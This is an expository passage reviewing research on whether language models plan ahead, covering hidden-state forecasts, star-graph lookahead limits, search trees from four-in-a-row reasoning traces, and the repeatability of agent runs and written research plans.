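Yan and colleagues assume that human text is slightly foreign to a model because it differs in many small ways from the model's own writing. When a person writes the prompt, many responses are therefore about equally plausible to the model. The likelihood is vague, so the prior dominates and the first plan is a typical one. As the model writes, its own text fills the context, the likelihood sharpens, and the plan shifts towards one that fits the prompt. The plan should then change little. On this account, hidden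 states near the start predict little about later text because the plan they contain is about to be replaced.

Two experiments test the account, both with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one, each model guessed the heights of randomly chosen British adults, one after another, at temperature zero, producing 69 sequences of 60 guesses. Each sequence started from a different height between 151 and 220 centimetres. The researchers then used regression to predict later guesses from earlier hidden states. The predictions were good for the next guess or so, but got much worse beyond it. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, the third guess ahead, the fit improved as the sequence went on. The share of variation it explained rose to nearly 80% for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen.

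In the other experiment, the model saw 64 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and was asked to write 64 more. The researchers used seven different means, from −50 to 50, and didn't tell the model which one applied. They then showed the model only its own 64 numbers and asked it to continue again. If the false start is caused by text the model didn't write, the second attempt should begin closer to the mean.

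Llama's first number was sometimes closer to the true mean after its own sample than after the real one. With a true mean of 10, it averaged −1.9 after the real sample and 9.4 after its own. With a mean of 30, it moved further away, from 29.4 to 33.7. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two attempts was statistically significant, although the number of conditions with a significant deviation from the true mean fell from four to two. After a real sample, the first numbers tended to be too low and the later ones recovered, which matches the predicted sequence of bias and correction. The evidence for the part of the prediction about the model's own text is much weaker.

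The height experiment has a more basic problem. At temperature zero, a model writing number after number can easily fall into a repeating pattern, which would make later guesses highly predictable without any planning, just as 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable. Yan and colleagues chose the task because the guesses were supposed to be independent of one another, but telling a model to guess at random doesn't ensure that it does. They also fitted the regression to only 69 sequences, using several thousand numbers from each hidden state, so it could find patterns by accident. Its built-in penalty for complexity limits that risk, but they report no test on sequences it had not been fitted to. They also changed nothing inside the models, so the experiment meets neither of the two causal conditions.

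None of this refutes the account. It predicts that each call in a prompt chain might begin with its own false start, because each call typically adds a new instruction written by a person. Nobody seems to have tested this. Yan and colleagues say they don't know whether free text behaves like their number sequences, and two small models listing numbers are very different from a model planning a trip.

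### How many steps fit into one forward pass?

*The Depth Ceiling*, by Xu and colleagues, measures how many steps ahead a model can plan. It uses star graphs, which are maps like the courier's with several streets of equal length. The model must name the first place on the way to a given end point, without writing anything else.

With three streets of three places each, the list of connections might be 6–3, 4–8, 9–2, 5–10, 1–6, 2–7, 4–1, 8–5, 4–9. The start is 4 and the target is 3. From 4 the model can go to 8, 1 or 9. Nothing near the start favours any of them, and each appears twice in the list, as do the places halfway along the streets. The quickest method is to work back from the target. 3 connects only to 6, 6 leads to 1, and 1 is next to the start, so the answer is 1. This takes three lookups, each dependent on the one before, and all of them have to happen inside the layers during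 a single pass. Working outwards from 4 also takes three rounds, but the model would have to keep track of three streets at once.

Xu and colleagues report accuracy corrected for guessing, which they call skill. A model that guesses has a skill of 0, and one that is always right has a skill of 1. On the three-street map, a model that is always wrong scores −0.5. A model gets credit for a depth if, for at least one number of streets, its skill is high enough that guessing would reach it less than once in 100,000 tests. This is a low bar, since 26 right answers are enough with ten streets and 100 test maps.

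The researchers trained each model on maps of a single depth and showed it only the right answers. The smallest model, with 1.6 million parameters, was trained from scratch on this task. The others were existing language models that the researchers fine-tuned, which means training them a little further on the new task. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they put three example maps in its prompt instead, with the answers but no intermediate steps.

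| Model | How it learned the task | Deepest maps above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny network | trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3 8B | fine-tuned | 4 steps |
| Qwen 3 32B | fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | three examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

The enormous increase in size from the tiny network to GPT-4o added only two steps. Larger models handled many streets much better than long ones. The trained models also failed abruptly, with near-perfect scores at one depth and chance-level scores at the next. GPT-5.4 declined more gradually, with an average skill of 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, before falling to chance level at eight. Without examples, it got no further than five steps.

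The tiny network appears to have worked backwards on the maps it could solve. When these had four or five streets, its early layers attended mostly to the target and its later layers to places nearer the start. Doubling or quadrupling the number of layers didn't enable it to handle four steps.

Models could carry out more steps than they could learn directly. Models fine-tuned on six-, seven- or eight-step maps did no better than guessing, but models fine-tuned only on five-step maps beat guessing on maps of up to eight steps. The likely reason is that training gave credit only for the correct final place, so a model that made four of six lookups correctly got none and training had nothing to build on. A model that has learned the method on shorter maps can repeat the lookup a few more times before it fails. The errors fit this explanation. When the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B failed on longer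 maps, 95% of its wrong answers were on the correct street but at the wrong place, as if it had stopped tracing too soon.

This also explains why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other. As Xu and colleagues describe them, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found that models trained to predict the next token failed completely on star graphs, while Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small models that searched at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly in one pass. Saparov and colleagues had mixed easy problems with hard ones. A model that can already make three lookups needs only one more to solve a four-step map, so training rewards each small improvement and the model can progress to harder problems. The ceiling of five therefore limits what a model discovers without help, not what a network of that kind can compute.

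This limit disappears when the model is allowed to write out intermediate steps. Xu and colleagues trained the Qwen models to write the route backwards from the target, place by place, before answering. Within about 20 training updates, the models solved maps of every depth tried, including twenty steps, with an average skill of at least 0.99. Each written place becomes input for the next token, so no single pass has to do more than one lookup. The result shows that the models can carry out a long search in writing, but because they were taught the method, it is little evidence of whether they would think of it themselves.

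It is unclear how well the numbers apply outside star graphs. The maps were designed to contain no hints, but real tasks contain many. For instance, a traveller's budget makes an expensive boat stand out in the prompt. Models may also have had graded practice on familiar tasks, which the star graph tests didn't provide, since training text contains easy and hard versions of most things. Hints and practice could both let a model look more than seven steps ahead, or appear to. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models, and its successors may look further ahead.

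### What this leaves a chain to work with

A call in a prompt chain can consist of hundreds of forward passes, one for each token it writes. If the call writes only a decision, such as which castle ticket to buy, the model has very few passes in which to look ahead, and the star graph results suggest that each pass can trace only a handful of dependent steps. That is enough for the weekend trip. On a two-week trip, whether the guided tour on day two is affordable may depend on the hotel on day five, which depends on the train on day eight, and so on, and the model would have to work through these choices without writing them down.

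Only text passes between calls, so a latent plan has to form again in each one. This can happen if the new prompt repeats the old one word for word and adds new text after it, because the same model will then compute the same hidden states for the repeated part. Many chains instead put a new instruction at the top or pass on only the previous output, so the model reads the old text in a new context.

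Hanna and Ameisen, Yan and colleagues, and the two groups led by researchers named Xu all tested single calls. Evidence from real chains comes from Cui and Luo (2026), whose paper *Do Agents Think Deeper?* examines agents working on research questions, programming and tables. One model, Minimax-M2, generated all the runs, with the result of each tool call going back into the context. Cui and Luo fed these records to several models and examined the models' layers turn by turn.

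Cui and Luo skipped a layer and measured how much this changed the computation in later layers. In the first turn of a programming task, skipping a layer in Qwen3-30B-Thinking mostly affected a few nearby layers. By the fourth turn, the effects were denser and extended through most of the network. They also compared what each layer added with the existing state. Early in a run, the additions mostly reinforced that state. By the fifth turn, many layers' additions opposed it, which they interpret as correction.

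Later calls in a chain therefore seem to use more of the network's layers, but this doesn't show that the model is planning ahead. It could need the extra layers just to find its place in a long record of earlier steps. Part of the increase may also come from the measurement, which takes the largest effect at any position in the text, since later turns have more positions to search. Cui and Luo didn't compare the runs with equally long texts that require no planning, which would have helped to show whether planning explains the increase.

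Their results bear on the idea that a model's own text steadies its plans. Qwen3 showed the same change on runs written by Minimax as Minimax did on its own runs, so familiarity with the writing isn't what recruits the extra layers.

If keeping track of a long run takes up much of the network, less may be left for looking ahead, just when mistakes have had time to build up. This is a guess, since nobody has run the star graphs at the end of a twenty-turn chain. But a designer can avoid depending on the answer by having each call write down how its choice will affect later steps. For the two-week trip, the call for day two would list the remaining money, the train and the hotel before it picks a ticket. Each sum then takes one short step, and the call for day three can read the result.

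## When a model writes out possible futures, does it act on them?

A model may write down how a choice will affect later steps and then choose without using what it wrote. In the weekend trip example, the model might write in the Saturday call that the guided tour rules out Sunday's boat, and then book the tour anyway. Anyone reading the reasoning would take the note as evidence of planning. To test whether a model uses such notes, researchers need a task where the text names possible futures precisely enough to count them.

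Chen, Li and colleagues used the game four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four of their pieces wins. Unlike in Connect Four, players can place a piece on any empty square. The game is probably much rarer online than chess, so a model is less likely to have memorized good moves.

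### From reasoning text to a tree

The tournament had 27 entrants, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B each counted as two entrants, at different levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games. On each turn, the model received the rules, the current board and its colour, and returned one move. Outsiders can see at most a summary of the closed models' reasoning, so the analysis covers only the 14 entrants whose full reasoning text was available, including DeepSeek's R1. These produced 9,696 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before giving its move.

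GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. The first level holds the moves the model considered, the second the replies it predicted from its opponent, the third its own answers to those, and so on. A tree's breadth is its number of first moves, and its depth is the number of moves in its longest line, counting both players. GPT-5 had to leave out squares that appeared in the trace only to describe the board. A simple program that collected every coordinate found an average of 18.1 per trace, while a human reader found 6.3 moves.

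To check the extraction, the human reader built trees for 140 traces by hand. For a human tree $T$ and an extracted tree $T'$, the similarity is

$$\mathrm{Sim} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TED}(T, T')}{\max(|T|, |T'|)}$$

where TED is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other and $|T|$ is the number of moves in a tree. The average was 0.956, roughly what a single stray move in a tree of 20 would give. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of traces and the whole tree exactly right in 75%. It found 97% of the first moves but only 84% of the moves at depth four. It also added wrong moves at about the rate it missed real ones, so the trees should not look systematically too shallow.

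The similarity measure comes from *ReJump* (2025), an earlier method for extracting trees from reasoning. *ReJump* also records the order in which a model visits the positions, including when it goes back to check one or try something else. The four-in-a-row trees leave out this order, so a move the model examined and rejected looks the same as one it favored.

### One tree, two predictions

Suppose white's trace includes two possible first moves, one that makes three in a row and one near the centre. The invented scores below show how good each position is for white.

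| Position | Score at a glance | Score after looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| White makes three in a row | 5 | −3 |
| → Black blocks, making its own three | −3 | −3 |
| White plays near the centre | 2 | 1 |
| → Black replies on the left | 1 | 1 |
| → Black replies on the right | 3 | 4 |
| → → White extends a pair | 4 | 4 |
| → → White blocks | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses minimax, which starts at the ends of the branches and works back. After black's reply on the right, white would take the 4 over the 0, so that reply is worth 4. Black would rather leave white with 1, so the move near the centre is worth 1. Making three in a row is worth −3, because the only reply in the trace leads to a position with that value. A player who uses the full tree plays near the centre. A myopic player looks only at the position right after each first move and makes three in a row, because that position is worth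 5 and the one near the centre is worth 2.

Chen and colleagues also tried a rule that mixes the two:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,m(s)$$

$h(s)$ is the score of position $s$ without looking ahead. $m(s)$ is the value of the next position that is best for the player to move: the highest value on white's turn and the lowest on black's. At the end of a branch, $V$ equals $h$. With $\gamma = 0$ the rule is myopic, and with $\gamma = 1$ it uses the full tree. In the example, the choice changes when $\gamma$ passes 3/7, or about 0.43.

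The glance score adds up each player's pairs, threes and fours and their closeness to the centre, with weights fitted to each language model's own moves. A softmax at a temperature of 1 then turns the values into probabilities. The myopic rule gives three in a row a probability of 95%, while the full-tree rule gives it less than 2%, so if the model makes three in a row, that is strong evidence for the myopic rule.

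### Broad trees won more games

The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across the 14 entrants, with a mean of 1.78. Entrants with bigger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B built bigger trees and won more at high effort than at medium effort, but the extra reasoning could also have helped it read the board correctly. Depth showed no significant benefit once breadth was taken into account ($p = 0.82$, against $p = 0.0025$ for breadth). However, there were only 14 entrants, and depth and breadth rose together, so depth may still help modestly.

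The fitted rules are better evidence. Llama 3.3 70B produced too few usable trees, but for each of the other 13 entrants the myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full tree did. On turns where the rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone 512 times. The fitted $\gamma$ was close to zero for every entrant. Chen and colleagues also generated artificial moves from each rule, and for 12 of the 13 entrants their method correctly identified both rules. These results give some measured support for treating step-by-step reasoning as greedy choice, which Wang and colleagues had assumed by definition.

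The glance score counts the opponent's threats, so a myopic player that gives them enough weight will block a three without looking ahead to the loss that would otherwise follow. The entrants that gave those threats more weight won more games.

The comparison may be unfair to the full-tree rule, however, because the trees are so sparse. In the traces that the human reader annotated, 800 of the 1,150 moves were first moves and only 186 were replies to them, so most candidates had no reply. The rule therefore compares some positions right after white's move with others after black has replied, which tend to look worse for white. If a model writes the longest continuations for the moves it goes on to play, the rule will score those moves too low. The fitted weights account for whose turn it is, which should correct some of this bias, but perhaps not all.

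The result also depends on which patterns the score counts. Chen and colleagues repeated the fit with a more general score that counts every mixture of pieces in each line of four squares. The myopic rule still fitted all 13 entrants better, but $\gamma$ rose from zero to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. The paper's claim that the best model of these choices leaves out deep moves "entirely" looks too strong for those three.

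### Deleting the lookahead

In another experiment, which doesn't depend on any scoring rule, Chen and colleagues deleted some paragraphs from traces by three of the models and gave the rest back to each model as its own reasoning. The model then had to name a move at temperature zero in at most 64 tokens, which left no room for further reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the paragraphs, and its labels agreed closely with a human reader's on a sample of 150.

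Deleting only the final statement of the chosen move changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often also deleting paragraphs about one candidate changed the move, for each of the three models.

| Paragraphs deleted | About the chosen move | About the most-discussed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except those naming only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
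| As above, but also keeping those naming only replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The written reasoning affects the move, since deleting everything about the chosen candidate changed the move in a third or more of turns. But keeping only the paragraphs that name first moves was almost enough to preserve the choice. The model also made the same move in 40% to 68% of turns after the whole discussion of it was deleted. In those cases, the description of the board, or whatever the model computes without writing it down, was evidently enough.

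However, the remaining paragraphs may still contain verdicts that the model reached by looking ahead. For example, a model might work through three replies and then write "so (2,4) is strong". That sentence stays in because it names only a first move. The experiment therefore shows that a model hardly needs its lookahead once the verdict is written, but not that the verdict came from somewhere else. A better test would change an imagined reply, for instance by turning a harmless block into a win for black, and then let the model write a new verdict.

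Tracking the preference for a move sentence by sentence would also help. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) does something similar in games where players repeatedly cooperate or defect. It follows the model's estimate of its opponent and its inclination to defect through the trace, and masks parts of the text to see what depends on them. In one round, the model had begun to identify its opponent correctly, then reread an old defection in the record and settled on a wrong answer for the rest of the round. The same method could show whether a model playing four-in-a-row changes its preferred move when it writes out a bad reply.

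### Do people look further ahead?

Chen and colleagues compare their planning depths of 1.00 to 3.48 moves with 4 to 6 for people playing the same game. The human figure comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). The players in that study wrote no traces, so the researchers inferred depth from their moves. They built a program that searches for good moves with some human failings, such as overlooking patterns at random and dropping lines that look unpromising. They fitted its settings, including the size of the search and the rate of oversights, to each person's moves. The fitted program predicted about 41% of the moves held back from the fitting. Depth is the length of the line of play that the fitted program rates best for both sides.

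That is a very different quantity from the number of moves someone mentions. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that players' own accounts and earlier studies suggest lower numbers. Their program often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower depths. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins and colleagues ran a closely related program at the average setting from the human data. It expanded the tree 636 times for a single move, which is more than anyone could write down. A language model's trace may also omit lookahead that happens in its hidden states, so the model's figure could be too low. The gap between 2 and 5 may be real, but we can't establish that from these numbers.

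The other contrast is that a tree search predicted people's moves better than a myopic rule did, while the myopic rule was better at predicting language models' moves. This contrast is more interesting but has a similar flaw. Van Opheusden's program could build whatever tree best explained people's moves, but Chen and colleagues had to use the tree in the language model's text. Fitting van Opheusden's program to the models' moves, without the traces, would allow a fair comparison.

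Human skill in this game also depends on more than planning depth. Over five sessions, 30 participants gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. People's planning depth also varies with the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, which used puzzles that needed between one and eight steps of planning, people's first attempts best matched a planner that looked only as many steps ahead as the puzzle required.

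Language models playing an unfamiliar game may be closer to beginners, who according to Collins and colleagues use quick, shallow simulation. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) found that people who repeatedly played several games moved away from greedy choices, such as flipping as many discs as possible in Othello, towards moves with better long-term prospects. Agents designed to learn from their own past games made only noisy gains that did not last. The study scored moves rather than reasoning, so better choices might come from better habits rather than from looking further ahead.

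### When looking ahead does help

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out lines of play it doesn't use. It may be unable to combine values scattered through a long text, or it may have learned to react to visible threats instead. It may also be right to disregard its forecasts, if they become less accurate the further ahead they go. A test in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) makes this last reason plausible. Models had to work out the state of a game after five moves, with the game's usual terms disguised. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a success rate of 55%, and GPT-OSS-120B, one of the four-in-a-row players, had 0%. GPT-OSS-120B did far better in the simplest games, reaching 80% in one called "buttons", so how far ahead forecasts are reliable depends heavily on the game.

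*LEAD* (2026) had GPT-5.2 solve a puzzle in which rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. On the hardest step, the model was often wrong when it reached that step but right when it predicted it from a few steps earlier. *LEAD* therefore uses a vote among recent predictions to choose each step. The model's lookahead contains useful information, but it is the researchers' voting procedure that acts on it.

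Special training may teach a model to do this itself. Schultz and colleagues, in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), trained models to write a search tree and then a final choice based on it, which made them substantially better at several board games. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), used a version of minimax in words. Their model explains the positions after its best candidate moves, combines these into an explanation of which move is best now, and is then trained on the result. Seven rounds raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had considerable help, since it also reads the internal states of a strong chess network, and the chess program Stockfish checked its candidates during training. The rating also doesn't measure whether the move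 depends on the line the model writes beside it.

Training on results alone gives much less reason to expect lookahead. Nagar and Tan (2026, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*) trained small models on tic-tac-toe, rewarding legal or best moves and the correct format. The models found the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, up from at most 8% before training. But when the researchers rotated or mirrored a board, the best of these models chose the corresponding move only a little over half the time. Training mostly strengthened that model's internal features for whose turn it was and how far the game had gone. Forks, where one move creates two threats, remained weakly represented. These models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

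Nobody seems to have repeated the four-in-a-row analysis on another game or on 2026 models. The players in that analysis also started each turn with a fresh board and none of their earlier reasoning, whereas a prompt chain can pass a model's planned steps to later calls. A later call might then use a forecast that the first call ignored, or receive a wrong one.

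## Does the same chain produce the same plan when it is run again?

Repeatability matters in a chain because every later call builds on the first call's output. Researchers have mostly tested it on agents, and have usually compared actions or results rather than written plans.

### Why two runs differ

Sampling is the obvious reason runs differ, but they can differ even at a temperature of zero. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of such additions. This shifts the scores for the next token very slightly, which can change the token chosen when two are almost tied.

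In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had three models attempt 500 software problems in two agent programs, both at temperature zero and at the models' usual settings. They repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of problems solved varied at least as much between repetitions at temperature zero as at the usual settings.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change part of Django, a web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task. An early choice can evidently change the steps that follow, although one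 pair can't establish that the wording caused the failure. Most runs diverged within the first 1% of their text, but a difference in wording is weak evidence of a difference in plans.

Tools also add variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. On an unchanged desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three runs on 61% of tasks. When two of the three runs used desktops with cosmetic changes, it did so on 56%.

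*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the widest spread in scores on tasks that involve several applications. It attributes the spread to early decisions, such as which application to open first. A small spread isn't always a good sign, since one model, Doubao, scored only 0.10 in all three runs.

### Success once, or every time

Some variation between runs is harmless. The traveller can still take the boat trip whether the plan puts the castle visit in the morning or the afternoon, but will miss it if the plan includes the guided tour. Counting successes over repeated runs shows how often variation makes the plan fail.

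Let $p_i$ be the chance that one run succeeds on task $i$, and let there be $N$ tasks. The chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, called pass@k, and the chance of success in all $k$, called pass^k, are

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^k$$

Both depend on how success is spread across the tasks. The table shows three chains that each succeed in 80% of single runs.

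| Tasks | At least one success in five runs | Success in all five |
|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | over 99.9% | 33% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | 99.5% | 54% |
| Four in five always succeed, the rest never do | 80% | 80% |

Researchers have to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, they can estimate the chance that five runs all succeed by counting the possible groups of five that contain only successes. That is 56 of 252 groups, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, which overestimates on average because a lucky count of successes raises the result more than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

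Among the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the software problems per run in one of the two programs. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If the problems had been equally hard, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The model must therefore solve some problems almost every time and others almost never, while its success on the rest varies by chance. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that an agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of desktop tasks and in all ten on about 36%, so on about 42% of tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

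Neither measure tests whether a chain repeats its plan. A chain may succeed five times using five different plans, while one that books the guided tour every time scores zero even though it is perfectly repeatable.

### The same tools with different details

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the actions that models took across repeated runs of the same task. Six models, all from 2025 or earlier, worked on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's email address and sending a message. Each model ran each task ten times at a temperature of 1. The ten simulated tools always gave the same response to the same request, so any variation came from the models.

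The first score, Tool Sequence Similarity (TSS), compares the order in which two runs used the tools. If it takes $e$ additions, removals or replacements to turn one list of tools into the other, and the longer list has $n$ entries, the pair scores $1 - e/n$. For example, a run that looks up a contact and then sends an email scores 0.67 against a run that searches the inbox before taking the same two steps.

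Argument Consistency (AC) compares the details the model filled in at each step, such as the recipient and text of an email. It divides the number of details that two calls share by the number of distinct details across both. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different texts share two of four distinct details, so they score 0.5.

The average TSS was 0.87 and the average AC was 0.69. The models usually chose similar tools in a similar order but varied the inputs they gave them. The gap of 0.18 is hard to interpret because the two scores are on different scales. AC treats "Alice" and "alice" as completely different, and it falls to zero wherever two runs use different tools at the same step.

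Most of the instructions also supplied much of the plan. For example, one asked the model to find an email from Acme Corp, look up Dave and schedule a meeting. Four vaguer tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", are better evidence about the models' own planning. On these, TSS fell to 0.79 and AC to 0.52. Llama 3.3 70B, the least consistent model, had a TSS of 0.54.

Models failed more often on tasks where their choice of tools varied between runs. Where a model's TSS on a task was at least 0.90, 90% of its runs were correct, compared with 61% where it was lower. Variation in details, measured by AC, had no clear relationship with success. The scoring accounts for part of the link with TSS, because a run had to use every tool on Yagubyan's list to count as correct. Hard tasks may also cause both varied actions and errors.

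The order of tools may be less steady in longer tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on web research and customer service, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. The agents used a similar mix of actions from run to run, but the order of those actions varied considerably more than the mix did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a task in more ways.

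### Do varied runs fail more often?

Yagubyan compares the results with those of an earlier question-answering study, Mehta's *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026). Mehta tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. The models could search for documents, open one, or give an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Yagubyan cites a range of 2.0 to 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs, but the current version of Mehta's paper gives 2.3 to 4.2.

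| Model | Different sequences in ten runs | Accuracy with at most two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | Gap on easy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86% | 60% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 86% | 53% | 6.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 87% | 41% | 16.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82% | 65% | 11.2 points |

The last column shows how much of the gap could be due to difficulty. Mehta called a question easy if the four models together got it right at least 80% of the time. Among those questions, the gap shrank for every model and disappeared for Claude. After a statistical adjustment for difficulty across all the questions, a link remained for the other three models but not for Claude. Inconsistency therefore seems to be a real warning sign for some models, though a much weaker one than the raw figures suggest.

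On the hardest questions, models that acted consistently often gave wrong answers. In 61 cases, a model used at most two action sequences across repeated runs of a hard question, and the automatic scoring marked its usual answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but in a slightly different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne", so most of the 61 were still wrong.

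Repeated mistakes also limit the benefit of running a chain several times. Taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy on the answered questions to 87% or 88% for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of questions unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point.

Yagubyan suggests detecting unreliable runs by checking their first two tool calls, since 60% of the first differences between runs appeared there. But even the hard office tasks took only about three calls on average, so there was little room for differences to appear later. In Mehta's study, agreement at the second step was little or no better than chance at predicting whether a model's usual answer was right.

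Mehta also varied the temperature on 20 of the questions, with five runs each. At temperature zero, Claude and Gemini used only one action sequence per question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different sequences and Llama 2.3. Accuracy was within two points of its level at 0.7, so making the actions more repeatable did not improve the answers. The hosting service can also affect repeatability. Gemini repeated its actions in over 99% of runs even at 0.7, until Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

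### Unclear instructions and changing strategies

A run can fail because the model chose a poor strategy or because it misread a vague request. If a task is to make a chart but the instructions don't specify where to save it, two runs may save it in different places, and the grading program may accept only one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues separated the two causes by rewriting the desktop tasks to include what the grading program required. They then ran the clarified tasks several times, had a model extract a plan from the successes and failures, and gave the agent this plan for the next set of runs. They refined the plan in a second round.

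| Share of tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clarified, with guidance from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with refined guidance | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, GPT-5 the most. Some of what looks like unstable planning is therefore a reasonable response to a vague prompt. The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, where people can't check a grading program to see what they need to clarify.

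Guidance from earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks by writing code and that the model reviewing the runs struggled to see the code's effects. Bad guidance can't explain Claude's whole decline, because tasks Claude had solved in all three attempts received no guidance, and some of those must have failed in the next round. A control group that reran the clarified tasks without guidance would have shown how much of each change was due to chance. The guided runs were also supervised, because the grading program labelled earlier runs as successes or failures and the extracted plan then supplied steps.

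A simpler way to make a chain more consistent is to write one plan and reuse it. The researchers tried this with three smaller models at temperature zero, with software that also prevents rounding differences. Each model wrote its plan from the instruction and the first screenshot. Compared with temperature zero alone, the fixed plan raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 16.6% to 21.9% for a Qwen model and from 18.0% to 18.8% for OpenCUA, but lowered it from 20.5% to 16.9% for UI-TARS. Any mistakes in the plan are repeated in every run, and one screenshot may not show enough to plan well.

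### Thirty research plans from one document

The most direct evidence about written plans comes from physics. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) built an agent that analyses measurements of light-emitting defects in crystals. A scientist gives the agent one document describing the experiment and its goals. The agent searches the literature and writes a research plan, then writes software for the plan, then carries out the analysis. The researchers fixed these three stages, but the agent decided which physical explanations to test and how.

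They generated the plan 30 times from the same document, for each of two experiments and with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. To compare two plans, they listed the explanations in each and computed

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two lists. If each plan lists five explanations and they share four, $F_1$ is 0.8. The researchers did the same for the methods of analysis.

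| Average overlap between plans | Sonnet 4.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, diamond experiment | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Explanations, silicon carbide experiment | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Methods, diamond experiment | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Methods, silicon carbide experiment | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The plans shared core steps but differed in the details. For example, nearly every plan for the diamond experiment proposed testing for one, two and three light sources, and nearly every plan included some way to compare explanations, but the choice of algorithm changed. Differences in what the agent read may have contributed to this variation. The sets of papers it opened in different runs overlapped by only 0.30 to 0.41, so two runs often began planning with different information.

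The team then held one plan fixed for each experiment and ran the analysis 35 times. In the diamond experiment, the middle half of the results for each measured quantity spanned less than 2% of the median. In the silicon carbide experiment, it spanned less than 0.1%, despite a few outliers with Sonnet.

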